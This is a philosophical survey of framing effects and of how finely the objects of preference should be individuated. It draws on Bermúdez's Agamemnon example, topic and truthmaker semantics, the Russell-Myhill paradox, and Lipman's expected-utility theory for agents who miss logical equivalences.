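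### Whether these differences survive recognition

None of these results shows that people keep their preferences after comparing the two descriptions. In *Against extensionality*, José Luis Bermúdez (2022) argues that some framing effects are rational, but he thinks that participants in the classic experiments typically fail to recognise that the options are equivalent. He notes that they tend to back-pedal when someone points this out, and that presenting both frames together reduces the effect. If he is right, most of these differences are belief-based. Bourgeois-Gironde, who thinks that the effects can outlast recognition, suggests that people focus on one piece of information, such as the number of survivors, and choose as if it were independent of the number of deaths. This seems a plausible account of how someone could know that the descriptions are equivalent without using that knowledge,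 but she might well change her mind if she had to consider both numbers together.

An experiment on patience comes closer to showing an outright difference in value. People discount the future less when they choose between "$5 today and $0 in a month" and "$0 today and $10 in a month" than when the descriptions leave out the zeros. Bermúdez, who cites this work by Eran Magen and colleagues, remarks that anyone can immediately see that the two formats are equivalent. He also cites a 1975 experiment in which children waited an average of 13 minutes for a larger reward if they thought of marshmallows as white, puffy clouds, but only 5 minutes if they thought of them as yummy and chewy. Neither effect depends on a proof that is difficult to find. But the results show that a description can affect how strongly something tempts people, and people might still regard the two descriptions as equally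 good when they compare them directly.

Another limitation is that the pairs in the disease and cancer problems are equivalent in meaning or by arithmetic, not by propositional logic alone. Deriving "400 people will die" from "200 people will be saved" requires knowing that 600 people are at risk, that each will either be saved or die, and that 600 − 200 = 400. It also requires assuming that "200" means exactly 200. Propositional logic treats the two sentences as unrelated units, like "It is raining" and "Ann has paid".

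Blume and colleagues use this in their theory by writing "68 patients are alive after one year" and "32 patients are dead after one year" as separate basic sentences, so the logic doesn't require an agent to treat them alike. The theorist can then model a sophisticated agent by adding the equivalence to her *theory*, the set of sentences she takes for granted, and a less sophisticated agent by leaving it out. This approach would need a further change to apply to the leaflet, because the two rules are logically equivalent whatever the customer takes for granted.

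Some participants may have had good reasons for their choices. Żuradzki (2022) argues in *Rational framing effects and morally valid reasons* that moral considerations, such as fairness or the distinction between doing harm and allowing it, may explain the shifts even in many of the standard experiments. For example, the gamble in the disease problem seems fairer than the certain programme in one respect, since it saves everyone or nobody. But this is true in both wordings, so fairness could explain the reversal only if one wording brought it to mind more than the other.

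### The case for outright differences

Bermúdez thinks that a rational person can keep valuing an outcome differently under two descriptions even when she knows that both are true of it. His main example comes from Aeschylus's play *Agamemnon*. The Greek fleet is stuck at Aulis without wind on its way to Troy, and a prophet tells Agamemnon, its commander, that only the sacrifice of his daughter Iphigenia will satisfy the goddess Artemis. Agamemnon prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, and he prefers failing them to murdering his daughter, even though he knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act.

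Bermúdez calls such preferences *quasi-cyclical*. In general, if F₁(o) and F₂(o) are two ways of describing the outcome o, and X is some alternative, the agent prefers F₁(o) to X and X to F₂(o), while knowing that both descriptions fit o. We can set out his argument that this may be rational in five steps:

1. People choose between outcomes that they conceive in some way, and never between bare outcomes.
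2. A rational person has reasons for her preferences, and which reasons she sees depends on how she conceives the outcome.
3. In a complicated decision she should be sensitive to the full range of reasons, so she should consider more than one description.
4. Sometimes she can neither ignore all the descriptions except one nor find a wider description that does justice to them all, and she then values the outcome differently under each.
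5. Preferences that come from deliberating as one should are themselves rational.

The second step is the most convincing. Bermúdez points to a local tax in Britain in the 1980s that went by two names. "Community charge" suggested that everyone should pay the same for equal access to services, while "poll tax" drew attention to how inequitable this was. Someone who had heard only one of the names might well have missed a consideration that mattered to her.

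The fifth step is more doubtful. A detective who investigates thoroughly may find good evidence that a suspect was in London at noon and good evidence that he was in Paris then. Ignoring either would be irrational, but that does not make it rational to believe both. A critic could say that Agamemnon, like the detective, has more work to do.

The philosopher Frederic Schick had earlier made the related argument, in *Understanding Action* (1991), that what people do depends on how they understand their options as well as on what they believe and want. One of his examples is George Orwell's account of the Spanish Civil War, in which Orwell did not shoot at an enemy soldier who was running half-dressed and holding up his trousers. Orwell had come to shoot fascists, but he now saw the man as a fellow creature. On Schick's view, both descriptions were true and Orwell could accept both, but his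 beliefs did not determine which he would act on. If people want or reject an option as they understand it, Orwell could want to shoot a fascist and not want to shoot a fellow creature without being mistaken about anything.

This explains well why Orwell held his fire, but it does less to show that outright differences are rational. One understanding seems to have replaced the other, so he need not have valued the shot in two ways at once. He may also have learned a relevant fact, that the man was in no position to threaten him. Schick later tried to give his idea a formal basis in *Ambiguity and Logic*. Bourgeois-Gironde shares the intuition behind this attempt but considers it unsuccessful as formal work.

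Agamemnon's descriptions are not logically equivalent, or even true in the same possible worlds, because in some worlds Artemis demands nothing and the killing is only a murder. But he is certain that one is true if and only if the other is, and in Jeffrey's theory this certainty has the same effect as a proof. Let M be "Agamemnon murders his daughter" and F be "Agamemnon follows Artemis's will". M divides into "M and F" and "M and not F". The second has probability zero, so it has no weight in the average, and Des(M) = Des(M and F). In the same way, Des(F) = Des(M and F), so M and F must be equally desirable. If Agamemnon's preferences are rational and are as Bermúdez describes them, Jeffrey's theory is wrong about him.

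### Whether the preferences form a cycle

Bermúdez denies that Agamemnon's preferences are cyclical, against the objection that Agamemnon prefers one outcome to an alternative and the alternative to that same outcome. He accepts that cyclical preferences are irrational. An agent who has them always likes something better than whatever she chooses. But on his view, the objects of preference are outcomes under a description. Agamemnon ranks following Artemis's will first, failing the ships second and murdering his daughter third. The first and third describe the same outcome, but they are separate items in the ranking, so there is no cycle.

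This answer makes the ranking consistent, but it does not settle what Agamemnon should do. He can only kill Iphigenia or spare her, and killing her is at both the top and the bottom of his ranking. He could kill her to get what he ranks first or spare her to avoid what he ranks last, and the ranking gives no basis for choosing between these.

Bermúdez describes how such preferences can guide choice in cases of self-control. Someone who would rather have another drink now than a clear head in the morning may still prefer "having successfully resisted" to the drink. She knows that "a clear head in the morning" and "having successfully resisted" both describe abstaining, and by abstaining she chooses the option she most prefers. But if she always follows the most attractive description, she could also end up choosing the drink, since she could describe it as celebrating with her oldest friends.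 We need a further principle to determine which description should guide her, and the reasons for that principle could perhaps be counted directly in the value of the outcome.

Lau argues in *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle* that if resisting temptation has value, abstaining had that value from the start, and the person who ignored it had miscalculated. He says the same about an example from game theory, in which two people are stuck in a snowdrift and each can dig or stay in the warm car. One driver at first ranks staying inside while the other digs above digging together. After thinking about fairness, he ranks digging together first. Bermúdez assigns the two rankings to an "I" frame and a "we" frame, and thinks the driver can rationally hold both. Lau thinks the driver has noticed that his first choice was unfair and revised his opinion.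 Lau's reading seems more natural here, since the driver would have little reason to keep his earlier ranking.

### General preferences and particular choices

Lau also replies to the Agamemnon example. Someone who says she prefers coffee to tea usually means other things being equal, so she can choose tea over an overpriced, watery coffee without contradicting herself. On this reading, Agamemnon prefers failing his people to murdering his daughter, and following Artemis's will to failing his people, only other things being equal. Neither preference settles how he ranks this particular killing, which would both murder his daughter and follow Artemis's will. Lau thinks that once Agamemnon takes everything into account, it is rational for him to kill her, whichever description he uses.

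Bermúdez's article provides the basis for an answer. He treats both preferences as attitudes to Iphigenia's death, not to murder or obedience in general. He also denies that an agent can always bring the reasons together from a single point of view. Macbeth, another of his examples, has a motive for killing King Duncan when he thinks of bravely taking the throne, but he can barely see that motive when he thinks of his duties as Duncan's host and kinsman.

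The dispute therefore depends mainly on the fourth step of Bermúdez's argument. Someone may still be able to weigh a reason against the others even if it is hard to see from one point of view. In the speech Bermúdez quotes, Agamemnon mentions both the altar and the alliance and asks which is worse, so he is already trying to compare them. Lau's reading fits the speech better, but it requires the comparison to have an answer, which Agamemnon may never find.

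If he doesn't, his preferences may be *incomplete*, meaning that he neither prefers one act to the other nor regards them as equally good. Two of the 27 commentaries that Bermúdez answered in *Frames and rationality* (2022) have incomplete preferences in their titles. Blume and colleagues explain that theorists can represent incomplete preferences with a set of utility functions instead of just one. Suppose one function gives the killing 10 and the other gives it 0, while both give 5 to failing the ships. Agamemnon has a settled preference only where the functions agree, and here they disagree about which act is better. A description might lead him to act on one function rather than the other. But each function gives the killing the same value however he describes it, so this account explains his wavering without any outright difference in value between descriptions. Bermúdez makes the stronger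 claim that Agamemnon has both preferences at once, but Agamemnon's behaviour doesn't seem to require it.

### Describing the outcomes more finely

Decision theorists often deal with an apparent counterexample by including whatever the agent cares about in the description of the outcome. Lau does this with research on mindsets, which suggests that people are more likely to succeed if they regard intelligence as something they can develop. If a project will succeed only with the right mindset, then the agent is choosing the project together with a commitment to that mindset. The project with the mindset and the project without it are different outcomes, so they can differ in value, and rewording either one still doesn't change its value.

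Redescription needs some limit, because otherwise it can make any preferences consistent. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples. We could remove the cycle by saying that an apple chosen over a banana is a different outcome from an apple turned down for a cherry. This would be legitimate if she cared about what she had turned down, but we would need some reason to think she does.

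For the mindset example there is such a reason, since the mindset affects whether the project succeeds. Agamemnon has no similar reason to distinguish killing his daughter while thinking of obedience from killing her while thinking of murder, because the thought is not what horrifies him. If a drug made him think only of obedience, he would still be killing Iphigenia, and it would be strange to say that the drug had removed his reason not to. It is better to redescribe the killing as both obedience and murder, but then there is one outcome with one value, as Jeffrey's theory requires.

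Bermúdez would object that this fuller description is also a frame. He holds that people can't choose between outcomes without describing or conceiving of them in some way, and he remarks that it seems to be frames all the way down. Adding a state of mind to the outcome doesn't avoid this, since one can see killing with only obedience in mind as piety or as self-deception. Lau answers that if every reason is relative to a frame, the rationality of every decision presumably is too, and there may be no fact about whether Agamemnon decides rationally. Bermúdez can accept that all thought involves some description without accepting Lau's conclusion, but he then needs to explain why a fuller description isn't better than two partial ones. In his fourth step, he claims only that the agent sometimes can't find a fuller one.

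Even if Bermúdez's argument succeeds, it supports outright differences in value only between equivalent sentences that bring different reasons to mind. The two wordings of the leaflet may do that, since one suggests protection for weak learners and the other suggests a bribe. But "The school is honest and cheap" and "The school is cheap and honest" give a customer the same reasons, as do "Ann passes" and "It is not the case that Ann does not pass". A value function on sentences could give different values to the members of these pairs too, and the argument gives no reason to think that would be rational.

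## How finely the objects of value should be divided

A theorist may want to allow "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" to differ in value, but see no reason to distinguish "honest and cheap" from "cheap and honest". Sets of worlds are too coarse for this, and sentences are too fine. Philosophers have developed several kinds of object in between, mostly to describe belief and meaning, and a decision theorist could assign value to any of them.

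### Topics, truthmakers and structured propositions

The simplest addition to a set of worlds is a *topic*, which is what a sentence is about. In *The Logic of Framing Effects*, Berto and Özgün (2023) treat the content of a sentence as its set of worlds together with its topic, so two sentences have the same content if they match in both. Any two topics fuse into a single topic, and order and repetition make no difference. One topic is part of another if fusing it with the other leaves the other unchanged. "And", "or" and "not" have no topic of their own, so "John is tall and handsome" and "John is tall or handsome" are both about John's height and looks, though they are true in different worlds.

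The philosopher Kit Fine instead uses *exact truthmakers*, which are states, or pieces of how things might be, that make a sentence true and contain nothing irrelevant to its truth. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the state of Daniel playing backgammon while Franz naps is not an exact truthmaker for "Franz is napping", because it includes the backgammon. A state makes "A or B" true if it makes either part true, and it makes "A and B" true if it combines a truthmaker for A with a truthmaker for B. Similar rules cover the states that make sentences false. Two sentences have the same content if the same states make them true and the same states make them false.

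A *structured proposition* has parts in a definite arrangement. "Robin loves Batman" expresses the sequence of Robin, loving and Batman, and "Batman loves Robin" expresses a different sequence of the same three things. Fritz, Lederman and Uzquiano (2021) explain in *Closed Structure* that two sentences express the same structured proposition only if they have the same syntactic structure and their corresponding parts express the same things.

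The finest division takes sentences themselves as the objects of value, so two objects are the same only if they consist of the same words in the same order. This division is consistent in a simple setting. *Some remarks on semantics and expressiveness of the Sentential Calculus with Identity* (2021) concerns a logic that adds a connective meaning "is the same proposition as" to ordinary propositional logic, and includes a model in which any two different formulas denote different propositions.

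The table shows whether each account treats the members of a pair as one object or two. A and B are simple sentences about unrelated things.

| Pair | Sets of worlds | Worlds with a topic | Exact truthmakers | Structured propositions | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A and B" / "B and A" | one | one | one | two | two |
| "A" / "A, and B or not B" | one | two | two | two | two |
| "A" / "A, or A and B" | one | two | two | two | two |
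| Two unrelated theorems | one | two | two | two | two |
| "Furze is prickly" / "Gorse is prickly" | one | one | one | one | two |

Topics and truthmakers give the same results here, but truthmakers can draw finer distinctions. "A and (B or not B)" and "A or (A and B)" are true in the same worlds and are about the same things, so Berto and Özgün give them the same content. Fine gives them different contents, because every exact truthmaker for the first settles whether B is true, whereas a truthmaker for A alone makes the second true.

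The result for theorems depends on what topics are. David Lewis identified a topic with a way of dividing up the worlds, for example by the number of stars they contain. On this view, "2 + 2 = 4" and "Equilateral triangles are equiangular" would have the same trivial topic, because both are true in every world and so neither sentence's truth divides the worlds. Berto and Özgün avoid this by not building topics out of worlds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Igor Douven has complained that accounts of this kind don't specify when two simple sentences share a topic.

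### Whether a difference in value would make sense

The order of "A and B" can matter to someone who doesn't read to the end. Berto and Özgün mention a shopper who goes down a list of search results and stops at the first satisfactory item. She might never have bought that item if it had been further down. The order affects her only by determining which items she reads about. Once she has read the whole list, she has no reason to value it differently in another order.

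Someone who has forgotten about the weather can value "Ann passes" and "Ann passes, and it rains or it doesn't" differently. Suppose Ann's passing is worth 10 to her mother if it stays dry for the party and 4 if it rains, and the probability of rain is one half. Under the averaging rule, both sentences are worth 7. If her mother hadn't thought of rain, she might understandably value the shorter sentence at 10 and the longer one at 7. But the possibility of rain, which she notices when she reads the longer sentence, bears equally on the shorter one, so she should lower its value to 7 as well.

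The third pair is the most promising. *Hyperintensionality: For or Against?* (Fine and Williamson, 2026) discusses a boy, Johnny, who is told that he may have ice cream. Johnny argues that having ice cream is the same as having either ice cream or both ice cream and chocolate. Permission to do either of two things lets him choose between them, so he concludes that he may have chocolate too. Fine replies that "Johnny is having ice cream" and "Johnny is having ice cream, or ice cream and chocolate" differ in meaning, because only one fact could make the first true, while two could make the second true. He adds that this doesn't require extra distinctions among the facts, since the sentences differ in how they connect with the facts.

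A parent could prefer giving the shorter permission. If ice cream alone is worth 5 to her and ice cream with chocolate is worth −5, she might value each permission by the worst choice it explicitly offers, which gives 5 for the shorter and −5 for the longer. But the two permissions would lead Johnny to behave differently, and "She gives the shorter permission" and "She gives the longer permission" are true in different worlds. The two sentences about what Johnny is eating should have the same value as news. If he has chocolate with his ice cream one time in five, that value is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−5) = 3.

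A mathematician may care more about one of two conjectures than the other before anyone has proved them. Afterwards she may still find one theorem more beautiful, or be prouder of having proved it, but these are attitudes to the theorem or to her own achievement. Once she knows that neither theorem could have been false, it is hard to see what she would mean by saying that it is better that one is true than that the other is.

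"Furze" and "gorse" are two names for the same plant. A gardener who doesn't know this might want a hedge of one and not of the other, but she should stop once she finds out.

Each of these differences comes from ignorance or inattention, or else concerns something other than the truth of the two sentences. So if value were the only consideration, we could divide the objects quite coarsely. But the averaging rule multiplies an object's desirability by its probability, so beliefs and values need the same objects, and beliefs may need very fine ones. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility of someone who believes "A and B" without taking the small step to believing A.

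The two rules on the driving school's leaflet are both about learners, paying and failing, and for each learner the same states make both rules true, such as her not paying or her not failing. Neither topics nor exact truthmakers can therefore separate the rules, so a theorist who wants to represent the customer before she notices the equivalence also has to use structured propositions or sentences. The rules also involve a difficulty that Timothy Williamson raises in his debate with Fine. It is easy to say what makes "It is rainy or windy" true, but hard to say what makes "There are no dragons" true, except that there are none. Each rule is likewise a claim that there are no learners of a certain kind.

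### Adding preference to a model of belief

Berto and Özgün designed their model for a different kind of case, in which someone fully understands two equivalent sentences but has only one of their topics in mind. It has three parts:

1. The agent has a finite number of *memory cells*. Each consists of some information, represented by a non-empty set of worlds, and a topic.
2. One cell serves as her working memory. She *actively believes* a sentence if it is true in every world in that cell and its topic is part of the cell's topic.
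3. Her long-term memory combines all the cells. Its worlds are those that belong to every cell, and its topic is the fusion of all their topics. She has a *stored belief* (Berto and Özgün call it "passive") in a sentence if it is true in all those worlds and its topic is part of that larger topic.

A physician has in working memory a cell with the information that 90% of patients survive an operation, and the cell's topic is survival. "The mortality is 10%" is true in every world in that cell, but she doesn't actively believe it because mortality is not part of the cell's topic. If another of her cells has mortality as its topic, she has a stored belief in both sentences and in their equivalence.

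In this model, people reason perfectly about whatever they have in mind. If an active belief entails another sentence whose topic is also active, they actively believe that sentence too. The physician can't believe one description and not the other once both topics are active, so the model could explain only belief-based differences in value. Someone thinking about paying and failing couldn't overlook that the leaflet rules are equivalent.

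The physician example also depends on how we treat the word "dies". "Not" adds no topic, so "The patient survives" and "The patient does not survive" have the same topic. If "The patient dies" shares that topic too, the model no longer explains the physician's beliefs. Berto and Özgün can reply that "dies", unlike "does not survive", brings mortality to mind. That may be true, but it is a psychological claim that doesn't follow from the logic, so Douven's complaint has some force.

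The model doesn't include values, so a decision theorist would have to add them. A simple way would be to let each cell determine which considerations count. Suppose a surgeon gives 9 points to the survival of 90 patients and −4 points to the deaths of the other 10. The operation is then worth 9 when only survival is in her working memory, −4 when only mortality is, and 5 when both are. While any one cell is active, her values depend only on what is true in each world, so they can obey the averaging rule and give equivalent sentences the same value. The wording affects which value function she uses. Such a theory could explain many framing effects without attaching value to sentences.

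Khaitovich and Özgün come closer to a practical attitude in their logic of intention, where the topic of the decision problem limits what someone can intend. They describe a patient who will certainly lose his teeth without treatment and has a 50% chance of losing them with it. When he agrees to the treatment, he intends to have a 50% chance of saving his teeth but doesn't intend to have a 50% chance of losing them, even though he knows the two are equivalent. Their explanation is that he can reduce the risk but can't control what remains of it. But this is a difference in intention, and the patient may still value the two descriptions equally.

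### Values that depend on the language

If value attaches to sentences, it depends on the language in which someone expresses her options. Suppose the gardener knows that furze is gorse but still values "The hedge is furze" at 4 and "The hedge is gorse" at 6. French has one word for the plant, "ajonc", so both sentences have the same French translation. When she describes her options in French, there is no more reason to value that sentence at 4 than at 6.

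Abbreviations cause a similar problem. A solicitor might define "the Fee Rule" as short for "No learner who fails the test pays the fee". "The school keeps the Fee Rule" is a new string, so a value function on sentences could assign it −3 for a customer who values the original rule at 10. We could require an abbreviation to have the same value as the words it replaces, but then the objects of value are no longer just strings. New vocabulary adds infinitely many sentences, many of them equivalent to old ones, and the values of the old sentences do not constrain the values of the new ones.

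The usual reply is to group together sentences that say the same thing. Donald Davidson analysed "John believes that it is raining" as relating John to a sentence that says the same as "It is raining", so John need not speak English. A theory of value could use this relation, but its objects would then be groups of sentences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a related reason not to match propositions one to one with sentences is that different sentences can sometimes say the same thing.

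Using topics instead of sentences removes some of this dependence. Berto and Özgün allow different simple sentences to share a topic, as "furze" and "gorse" sentences presumably do. But suppose a language has no word for wind and calls the weather "matched" when it is both rainy and windy, or neither. Its speakers can express "It is windy" only as "It is rainy if and only if the weather is matched". Their sentence is true in the same worlds as ours, but it is also about rain, so it has a different content on the topic account. A defender could say that the translation is poor and the language needs a word for wind. That seems reasonable, but it assumes that some topics are simpler than others regardless of what language people speak.

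### The Russell-Myhill paradox

Structured propositions face a more serious problem, which Bertrand Russell discovered and John Myhill later revived. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell-Myhill Paradox* explains, for each class X of propositions there seems to be a proposition, p(X), that everything in X is true. If propositions are structured, X is part of p(X), so different classes give different propositions.

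Some of these propositions belong to the class they are about and others do not. Let R be the class of every p(X) that is not a member of X. A contradiction follows whether or not p(R) is a member of R. If it is a member, then p(R) = p(X) for some class X that does not contain it. Different classes give different propositions, so X must be R, and p(R) is not a member of R. If p(R) is not a member of R, then it meets the condition for membership, so it is a member.

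An agent can hope that every proposition in a class is true. If the objects of her preferences include a different structured proposition for every class of those objects, no such collection can exist, and a value function has nothing to apply to.

Treating propositions as sets of worlds avoids the paradox because different classes can then give the same proposition. For example, the class of "It is rainy" and "It is windy" differs from the class containing only "It is rainy and windy", but everything in the first is true in exactly the worlds where everything in the second is. Using sentences instead avoids this version of the paradox because a countable language doesn't have a sentence for every class of its sentences. Distinguishing propositions by topic may not avoid it. Sbardolini (2021), in *Aboutness Paradox*, interprets the paradox as depending on what propositions are about. If the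 proposition that everything in a class is true always has that class as its topic, different classes will again give different contents.

One reply is to sort propositions into levels, with a proposition about all the propositions at one level belonging to the next level up, so p(R) can't be a member of R. Russell reached his theory of types after several years of work on such paradoxes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Russell's Paradox* notes that the problems he found with propositions still affect structured accounts. He also added an axiom of reducibility, which lets lower levels replace higher ones for many purposes, but for structured propositions that axiom brings the contradiction back.

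Another reply denies that there is a proposition p(X) for every class X. In *Russell-Myhill and Grounding*, Kment argues that natural assumptions about which facts hold in virtue of others give independent reasons to reject the principles behind several versions of the paradox. He leaves the remaining versions for future work. Sbardolini's solution is *predicative*, meaning roughly that we can define a proposition only in terms of propositions already available. Williamson accepts that restrictions can prevent the paradox but objects that they complicate a theory and reduce its power. He prefers the coarser division by possible worlds. His objection has less force for a theory of preference, since few people need preferences about every class of propositions.

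### Sentences about their own desirability

A language with names for its own sentences and a word for the agent's desirabilities raises a further problem. Suppose every tautology has a desirability of 1, and let S be the sentence "S does not have a desirability of 1 or more". Assume that the agent knows her own desirabilities and draws the obvious conclusions from them. Assume also, as in Jeffrey's theory, that only sentences with a probability above zero have a desirability.

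If S has a desirability of 1 or more, S is false. The agent knows this, so S has probability zero and therefore no desirability. If S has a lower desirability or none, S is true and she is certain of it. But then S has the same desirability as the tautology "S or not-S", because not-S has no weight in the average. S therefore has a desirability of 1, which makes it false.

Coarser objects don't solve this problem if the language contains S, because the argument never gives equivalent sentences different values. But someone who starts from an abstract algebra of propositions doesn't have to assume it contains anything like S, while attaching value to sentences requires deciding which sentences the language includes.

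A *typed* language excludes S. Its lowest level contains sentences that describe the world without mentioning desirability, the next level describes how desirable those sentences are, and so on. A smoker can still wish that she valued smoking less, because that wish belongs one level above the value it concerns, but she can't express a wish about her values at every level at once.

We could instead give desirabilities to sentences of probability zero. S could then be false and have a desirability of 1 or more, but the agent would have to value a sentence she knows is false at least as highly as a tautology, just because of how the sentence refers to itself. Or we could let the agent be uncertain about her own desirabilities, so that S need not have a probability of 0 or 1. This is realistic for people, who often don't know exactly how much they want something, but it doesn't work for an agent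 that can always calculate its own values.

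## Expected utility for agents that miss equivalences

Someone who hasn't noticed that two sentences are equivalent can value them differently and still maximise expected utility. She gives some probability to circumstances in which one sentence is true and the other false, and she expects the two to have different results there. Such circumstances are impossible, but that doesn't change how expected utility is calculated. Since the 1990s, economists, philosophers and computer scientists have developed this idea into several theories, which differ mainly in what the agent chooses between and in how an observer could find out which impossible circumstances she considers.

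### The box and the 10,000th digit

Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, imagined offering someone a choice between $100 and a box that is empty if the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2 is 1 and contains $200 otherwise. Suppose the digit is not 1, so the box contains $200. A person who doesn't know this might think there is a one in ten chance that the box is empty, and she might take the $100 if she badly needed the money.

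In Savage's theory, the box is the same act as a sure $200, because the digit is the same in every consistent state. The theory therefore cannot represent her uncertainty, and it predicts that she will take the box if she prefers $200 to $100. She is uncertain even though she has all the information she needs. The rule for filling the box is on a blackboard in front of her, and Lipman suggests adding a pile of mathematics textbooks to the example for anyone who worries about definitions.

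Lipman traces the problem to the requirement that states be consistent, which makes the agent logically omniscient. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka had pointed out in 1975 that a theorist who uses states must either accept this result or include some logically inconsistent states. Hintikka called these *impossible possible worlds* because the agent treats them as possible when they are not. A world in which the 10,000th digit is 1 would be an example.

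Lipman gives three reasons not to add every impossible world to Savage's set of states while keeping the rest of Savage's theory. One is that Savage's agent has to rank every act, meaning every function from states to outcomes. The box example has only one possible state, because the digits of a square root don't vary, so an act is an amount of money. But if the agent can bet on any of the first 10,000 digits, and thinks each could be anything from 0 to 9, Lipman counts at least 100,000 states, and an act must specify an amount for each. (An agent who thought every sequence of 10,000 digits possible would need 10 to the power of 10,000 states.) It would be odd to model someone's limited reasoning by making her compare far more options than a perfect reasoner does.

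Many of the extra states would also be hard to make sense of. Suppose the box contains 200 × 1 dollars, and the agent understands multiplication but doesn't realise that this is $200. To represent her uncertainty, we need a state in which 200 × 1 is not 200. We can't describe this state in consistent detail, as we can describe a dry day when it is raining, because multiplication would have to work as usual while 200 × 1 was something else. We would therefore need a reason to include it.

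Lipman thinks the most important objection may be about conditional preferences. Savage's axioms concern what an agent would prefer supposing that some event has occurred, and with impossible states some of these suppositions are contradictory. For example, suppose that envelope a contains $10 more than envelope b, b contains $10 more than c, and c contains $10 more than a. We have no reason to expect anyone to have sensible preferences between the envelopes on that supposition. In 1967, Savage himself wrote that he was inclined to think that trying to extend his theory to agents who miss logical consequences would lead to paradox, though he couldn't prove it.

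### Deriving impossible worlds from preferences

Lipman treats impossible worlds as part of the theorist's account of the agent, like her probabilities and utilities. The agent ranks only the usual acts, which are functions from possible worlds to amounts of money, and the theorist infers from the agent's preferences which impossible worlds to add.

The evidence comes from how the agent's preferences change with information. Lipman starts with a set of pieces of information, such as sentences or formulas, and specifies which collections of them are consistent. A possible world is a consistent collection that would become inconsistent if we added any other piece from the set. For example, "p", "not p" and "p or not p" give two possible worlds, one containing "p" and "p or not p" and the other containing "not p" and "p or not p". For each consistent collection, the agent has a ranking of acts,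 which she reaches after receiving that information and thinking about it for as long as she is going to.

An ordinary expected utility maximiser ranks her options the same way after learning either of two logically equivalent pieces of information, because both rule out the same possible worlds. Suppose the driving school's customer wants to enrol after learning that the school keeps rule A, but not after learning that it keeps the equivalent rule A*. To account for this, Lipman would add an impossible world in which one rule is true and the other isn't. He says that an agent *recognises* an equivalence if two logically equivalent pieces of information leave her with the same ranking. He then looks for an *extended* set of states, containing all the possible worlds and perhaps some impossible ones, such that two pieces of information hold in exactly the same states if and only if she recognises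 them as equivalent.

The agent counts as maximising expected utility if the theorist can find four things that together reproduce her ranking after every piece of information: an extended set of states, a probability function on it, a utility function on money, and the amount that each act yields in each impossible world. The possible worlds that fit a piece of information must have positive probability, unless that information leaves her indifferent between all acts. Without this requirement, the theorist could give the possible worlds zero probability and represent almost any preferences.

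The conditions for such a representation depend on when one collection of information is *at least as informative* to the agent as another. I is at least as informative as J if she recognises I as equivalent either to J or to I and J together. If adding J to I makes no difference to her preferences, she has presumably worked out J from I already. Lipman shows that a representation exists only if her preferences satisfy these conditions:

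1. After any information that doesn't leave her indifferent between all acts, some way of giving each act a number reproduces her ranking.
2. If I is at least as informative as J, and J as K, then I is at least as informative as K.
3. I is at least as informative as J if and only if it is at least as informative as each single item in J.

When there are finitely many possible worlds and finitely many different rankings, these conditions are also sufficient if the set of information includes at least one contradiction. Without a contradiction, they are sufficient if her preferences satisfy *weak state independence*. This means that whenever she recognises her information as equivalent to a complete description of one possible world, she cares only about what each act yields in that world, and her utility for money has no upper limit, lower limit or gaps.

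Condition 2 is more restrictive than it looks. A student may be able to derive a lemma from the axioms, and a theorem from the lemma, but not have time to derive the theorem from the axioms. To her, the axioms are as informative as the lemma and the lemma is as informative as the theorem, but the axioms are not as informative as the theorem. Lipman accepts that his theory excludes such people. Condition 3 excludes someone who can work out each of two facts from what she knows but learns something more when she considers them together. These are surely among the most common ways to miss an equivalence.

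Lipman's conditions don't determine the extended set of states, and he places no restriction on what acts yield in impossible worlds. In one proof he gives every state the same probability, equates utility with money, and then chooses the amounts in the impossible worlds so that the totals rank the acts as the agent does. An agent's impossible worlds needn't reflect a mistake in logic, because Lipman can also represent agents who recognise every logical equivalence but break Savage's *sure-thing principle*, the principle that a preference between two acts shouldn't depend on states in which both yield the same outcome.

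We can learn more if we assume that the agent never misses an implication from one single statement to another. Lipman proves that the theorist can then build all her states from possible worlds using two operations. The first keeps only what several worlds have in common, which leaves the truth of some sentences open. The second combines the contents of the resulting descriptions, which can make both a sentence and its negation true.

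He suggests applying the theory to contracts. If one party dislikes risk and the other doesn't mind it, we would expect them to agree on a contract that gives the cautious party the same income in every possible world. But if the cautious party also considers impossible worlds, her income under that contract may seem to vary, and she may prefer a simpler contract that protects her less.

The theory doesn't quite cover the box, though. Since the agent ranks only functions on possible worlds, the box and a sure $200 are still the same act. While her information stays the same, she can't prefer $100 to the box and also prefer a sure $200 to $100, although we would expect a cautious person to have both preferences. Lipman mentions that defining acts on statements instead of states might fix this, but leaves it for later work.

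The philosopher Edward Elliott weakened the standard assumptions in a different way in *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents* (2017). His theorem covers agents who make mistakes in deduction, whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability, and who can represent only a limited range of propositions. It assumes that they maximise expected utility over a limited class of gambles, but allows them to fail to do so elsewhere. This is more realistic than requiring them to maximise expected utility everywhere, but the theorem implies less about their other behaviour.

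### Programs as objects of choice

Blume and colleagues let the agent choose between descriptions of options, written as simple computer programs. The programs are built from a finite number of *primitive tests*, which are yes-or-no questions such as whether the economy will be strong next year, and a finite number of *primitive choices*, such as buying 100 shares. Tests can be combined with "and" and "not" to form further tests. If t is a test and a and b are choices, then "if t then a else b" is also a choice, and it can appear inside a longer one. The theorist constructs the states and outcomes from the agent's preferences, along with her probabilities and utilities, instead of taking them as given.

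An *interpretation* assigns each test the set of states in which it is true, and each primitive choice an outcome in every state. The program "if t then a else b" has the outcome of a in states where t is true and the outcome of b in all others. An interpretation is *standard* if "not t" is true in exactly the states where t isn't, and "t and u" in exactly the states where both t and u are. Under a standard interpretation, the answers to the primitive tests determine the answers to all the others. With n primitive tests there are 2ⁿ combinations of answers, which Blume and colleagues call *atoms*, and every program amounts to a table that assigns a primitive choice to each atom. For example, "if t₁ then a else (if t₂ then b else c)" assigns a to both atoms in which t₁ is true, b to the atom in which only t₂ is true, and c to the atom in which neither is.

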